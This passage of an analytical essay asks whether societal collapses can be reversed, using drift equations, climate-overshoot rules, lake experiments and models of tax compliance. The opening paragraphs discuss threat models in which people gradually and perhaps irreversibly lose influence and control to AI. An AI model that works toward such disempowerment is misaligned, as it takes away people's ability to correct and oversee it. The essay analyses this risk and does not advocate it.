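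Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which could mean two things. One is that nobody could cut back on AI, because firms and states that did so would lose out to rivals. The pressure would then never end, so the argument wouldn't depend on whether influence could recover. The other is that people's influence would stay low even if AI use fell. This assumes that influence wouldn't recover, but the paper's own reasoning partly suggests it would. If people have influence because others need them, it should begin to return once states and firms need them again. The return could be slow, since Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI is about to take over.

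*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled, the pressure would stop growing, and the outcome would depend on whether people could then regain what they had lost.

In a reply to Christiano, Carl Shulman doubts that a society could remain partly in control for long. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he expects them to use it to "largely reverse" harms such as manipulation by feeds that maximize clicks, a prediction that assumes the damage is reversible. If they have lost the power to reverse such harms, he expects them to lose nearly all control.

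A simple equation shows what separates the two sides. Let e be the error, the gap between what a society's proxies reward and what its people value, on a scale from 0 to 100. Drift adds g points a year. If people always correct a fifth of the error each year, it settles at 5g. A drift of 4 holds the error at 20, a drift of 6 holds it at 30, and the error disappears gradually if the drift ends. But suppose the ability to correct weakens as the error grows, and vanishes when the error reaches 100:

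de/dt = g − 0.2e(1 − e/100)

Correction now removes at most 5 points a year, when the error is 50. With a drift of 4, the error settles at about 28, but if a shock pushes it past 72, it keeps growing. With a drift above 5, it grows from any starting point until nobody can correct it. The equation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how a society's ability to correct its proxies depends on how far they have already misled it.

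### How long can a pressure stay above the threshold?

Crossing a collapse threshold does not cause an immediate collapse. The system takes time to move, and if the pressure drops before it has moved too far, it returns. In the drift equation, suppose g jumps from 4 to a higher level and later drops back to 4. The society recovers if the error is still below 72 when the drift drops:

| Drift during the crossing | Excess over the threshold of 5 | Longest crossing that still allows recovery |
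|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 60 years |
| 6 | 1 | 35 years |
| 8 | 3 | 14 years |
| 12 | 7 | 6 years |

Climate scientists have studied such crossings because global warming may exceed some thresholds before it declines. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) used a simple model of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, and set its collapse threshold at 4°C of warming. The circulation collapsed when warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C of warming. It weakened sharply but then recovered when warming peaked 2°C above the threshold and settled within 1,150 years.

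For a pressure that rises above the threshold and falls back in a smooth arc, the paper gives a rule. The system recovers if

χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, τ is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the final, lower pressure, and χ is how far the pressure peaks above the threshold divided by how far the final pressure lies below it. If the crossing lasts twice as long, the pressure can safely peak only a quarter as far above the threshold. In the drift equation, τ is about 11 years at a drift of 4, so a 35-year crossing could safely peak about 1.6 points above the threshold.

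Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) derived this relation for slowly changing pressures in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe excess for short crossings is substantially smaller than this relation predicts. For a six-year crossing in the drift equation, the relation gives a safe excess of more than 50 points, while the limit in the table is 7. The table assumes that the pressure jumps suddenly instead of following a smooth arc, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

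Slow systems can stay past a threshold for longer without collapsing. In the models that Ritchie and colleagues used, ice caps and the Atlantic circulation could survive several centuries above their thresholds, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon only decades or years. If trust has a collapse threshold and changes over decades, a society that crosses the threshold may still have years to correct a harmful target. But the danger would be hard to notice, because trust would have fallen little by the time people needed to act. They would also need to reduce the pressure quickly, which they often can't do when it comes from a technology that firms and governments rely on.

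These results come from simple models of systems in isolation. Systems that affect each other may have a lower overall threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for cases in which one system drives another, based on how strong the link is and how much their speeds differ. The economy, culture and the state influence each other in both directions, so this rule is not enough to determine how long a society could safely delay correction.

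### Stopping a bloom at the first warning

Michael Pace, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, led a test of early correction in three lakes, published as *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017). The researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake, added them continuously to another and left the third alone. They had chosen statistical warning signs beforehand and set a limit for each. When the gradually enriched lake passed those limits, they stopped adding nutrients.

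Algae in that lake soon declined, and conditions became similar to those in the lake without added nutrients, according to the University of Virginia. The continuously enriched lake developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the warning.

The experiment shows that people can act on a warning in time, but it does not show that acting later would have failed. To test whether it would, the researchers would have needed another lake where they stopped adding nutrients only after a long bloom. Lake 304 in Canada recovered after two years of added phosphorus, so the lake in this experiment might also have recovered if the researchers had stopped later.

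The researchers could also stop the pressure at once, but a manager whose lake receives phosphorus from farm soil cannot. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace says the method can work if people can cut nutrients rapidly or treat the algae. He adds that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

### How reliable are the warning signs?

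Near a collapse threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the drift equation, a small extra error takes about 6 years to shrink by two thirds when the drift is 2, 11 years when it is 4 and 35 years when it is 4.9. New disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so measurements vary more widely (rising variance) and each one resembles the last more closely (rising autocorrelation). *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) lists both changes as key warning signs.

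Similar signs can appear across space. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found them in the pattern of measurements across an enriched lake before a bloom, but not in a lake without added nutrients. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers knew they were pushing the lake towards a bloom and had an unenriched lake for comparison, whereas managers usually have neither advantage.

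The warning signs may not appear before a collapse caused by a single large shock, and a pressure that rises quickly may leave too little time to detect them. They can also appear when no collapse threshold exists. The reversible lake (b = 0.66) takes about 95 time units to recover from a small disturbance at the phosphorus input where its response is steepest. The hysteretic lake (b = 0.60) takes about 90 time units at an input of 0.102, just below its collapse threshold. The signs therefore don't show whether the coming change would be hard to reverse.

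Even a fairly accurate test gives many false alarms if few systems are in danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes are close to a threshold, and a test detects 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others. It would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Acting on every warning may still make sense if a temporary cut in nutrients costs much less than a collapse.

Warning signs are much less practical for trust than for lakes. Sensors in a lake can take readings every few minutes, but surveys of trust usually happen once a year or less often. If researchers measured the error in the drift equation every year, the correlation between one year's value and the next would rise from 0.91 at a drift of 4 to 0.97 at a drift of 4.9. With 30 annual surveys, the standard error of that correlation would be about 0.07, which is larger than the rise of 0.06 they were looking for.

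### Remedies that change the feedback

If a feedback holds a system in its degraded state, people can try to break that feedback instead of reducing the pressure further. In *Alternative stable states and ecological restoration*, Sha, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend breaking such feedbacks in damaged ecosystems or strengthening those that support the healthy state. They add that managers still need to identify the recovery threshold.

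Removing fish from a murky shallow lake, as managers did at Lake Zwemlust, is one example of a strong push. It can make the water much clearer, but where nutrients stay high, the water usually becomes murky again within 5 to 10 years.

The drift equation shows why the effect of such a push can fade. With a drift of 4, a one-off effort that lowers the error from 80 to 70 is enough, because ordinary correction then brings it down to 28. With a drift of 6, even an error reduced to zero would climb back past 72 in about 43 years. A push gains time in that case, but the improvement can last only if the drift falls.

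#### Temporary bonuses

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) reports a test of a push on groups of four people who had fallen into a habit of low effort. Each person chose an effort between 0 and 40 and lost 5 points per unit. Everyone earned a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the group. At the initial bonus rate, each person earned 240 points if all four chose 40 and 200 if all chose zero. Someone who chose 10 while the others stayed at zero earned only 150, so nobody wanted to move first.

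When the researchers raised the bonus, many groups increased their effort, and a small raise worked about as well as a large one. Lowering the bonus again had little effect on groups that had already improved. A larger bonus did not help anyone who increased their effort alone, since the lowest effort in the group was still zero. The raise may have worked mainly by giving everyone a reason to expect the others to try again.

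This result differs from that of the performance payments to British family doctors, whose recorded performance fell when the payments ended. In the experiment, high effort paid for itself once everyone worked hard, even at the original bonus rate. A temporary reward is more likely to have a lasting effect where people mainly need to coordinate than where the work remains a burden to them. However, the experiment was short, and people in a real organization may have stronger reasons to distrust each other.

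#### Starting in one place

Spending a limited budget in one place first may achieve more than spreading it out. In Bouchaud's model of trust, if everyone responds to the town's average, a town stuck at 10 percent trust (J = 1.5 and F = 0.1) recovers only when the incentive rises to about 0.21 throughout the town.

If people respond mainly to their neighbours, a temporary incentive in one district could be enough to start a wider recovery. Suppose it raises trust there to 95 percent. A resident at the edge of the district, with half their neighbours outside it, would have a 59 percent chance of trusting others, and the area of trust would tend to spread. If the town's ordinary incentive were −0.1 instead, the chance would be 41 percent and the area would tend to shrink. The district also has to be large enough for trust to survive when surrounded by distrustful neighbours.

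#### Campaigns against corruption

Corruption can sustain itself in a similar way, because an official who refuses bribes gains little when colleagues and superiors take them. Hong Kong set up an independent anti-corruption commission in 1974, which combined prosecutions with public education and changes to office procedures. After police officers protested in 1977, the governor granted an amnesty for most earlier offences, which gave officers with a corrupt past less reason to resist. Georgia's new government went further in 2004 by dismissing the entire traffic police and hiring a smaller, better-paid force.

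Everyday bribery became much rarer in both places. These cases show that widespread corruption need not be permanent. They are weak evidence that a brief push is enough, because Hong Kong kept its commission and Georgia kept paying its new police more. Both governments also had unusual power to impose reforms, and people cite these campaigns partly because they succeeded.

### The cost of maintaining and restoring compliance

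*Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) compares the cost of keeping people honest with the cost of restoring honesty after a collapse. In the model, people either pay their taxes or cheat, and they tend to copy others who are doing better. The government spends a fixed share of its revenue on inspectors, who fine the cheaters they catch.

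Linking inspections to revenue can create a tipping point. Suppose the fine is 30 years' worth of tax and the government spends 2.7 percent of public money on enforcement. When nearly everyone pays, inspectors catch about 2.7 percent of cheaters a year, so the expected fine is about 0.8 of a year's tax. If half the population stops paying, revenue and inspections also halve, and the expected fine falls to about 0.4 of a year's tax. This makes cheating more attractive, which can reduce revenue further. The drift equation has a similar feedback, since the error weakens the means of correcting it.

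The model gives the following shares of public money and recovery times:

| Fine, in years of tax | Share needed to keep people paying | Share needed to restore payment | Recovery time with 10% more than that | Recovery time with 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 5.8% | 363 years | 90 years |
| 30 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 274 years | 87 years |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 236 years | 80 years |

Heavier fines lower the enforcement budget needed to keep people paying tax and the budget needed to get them paying again after they stop, but they widen the gap between the two. When fines are below about 4.7 years' tax, the two budgets are the same. A government that wants the cheapest enforcement will therefore tend to choose heavy fines, which make compliance harder to restore after a shock because the budget must rise further.

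Most of the cost of a collapse is the tax that people fail to pay during the decades it takes to recover. With a fine of 30 years' tax, about 84 percent of people cheat after a collapse, so revenue is roughly a sixth of its normal level. A budget of 3.7 percent of this reduced revenue is less money than 2.7 percent of normal revenue. Meacci and colleagues conclude that responding early to a drop in compliance matters more than the eventual size of the response.

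The damage may not be obvious early on. In a simulation with the same fine, the government slowly cut the enforcement budget. Compliance collapsed only when the budget had fallen to about 2.3 percent, below the 2.7 percent threshold, and returned only when the budget rose to about 4.2 percent.

A government can remove this tipping point by guaranteeing inspectors a fixed budget. Inspections then continue at the same rate when revenue falls, and the model has only one stable state. The budget that maintains compliance would also restore it after a collapse, though the government would have to find the money elsewhere while revenue was low.

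Revenue-linked funding creates a tipping point in this model only if it pays for something that changes people's incentives, such as fines or education. If inspectors only make cheaters resume paying, there is no second stable state. Meacci and colleagues warn that this result may not hold in a society with several classes of taxpayer. They took their rates of imitation and spontaneous honesty from an earlier model instead of estimating them from tax records, and faster imitation would shorten the recovery times. The decades and centuries in the table are therefore not forecasts for any real country.
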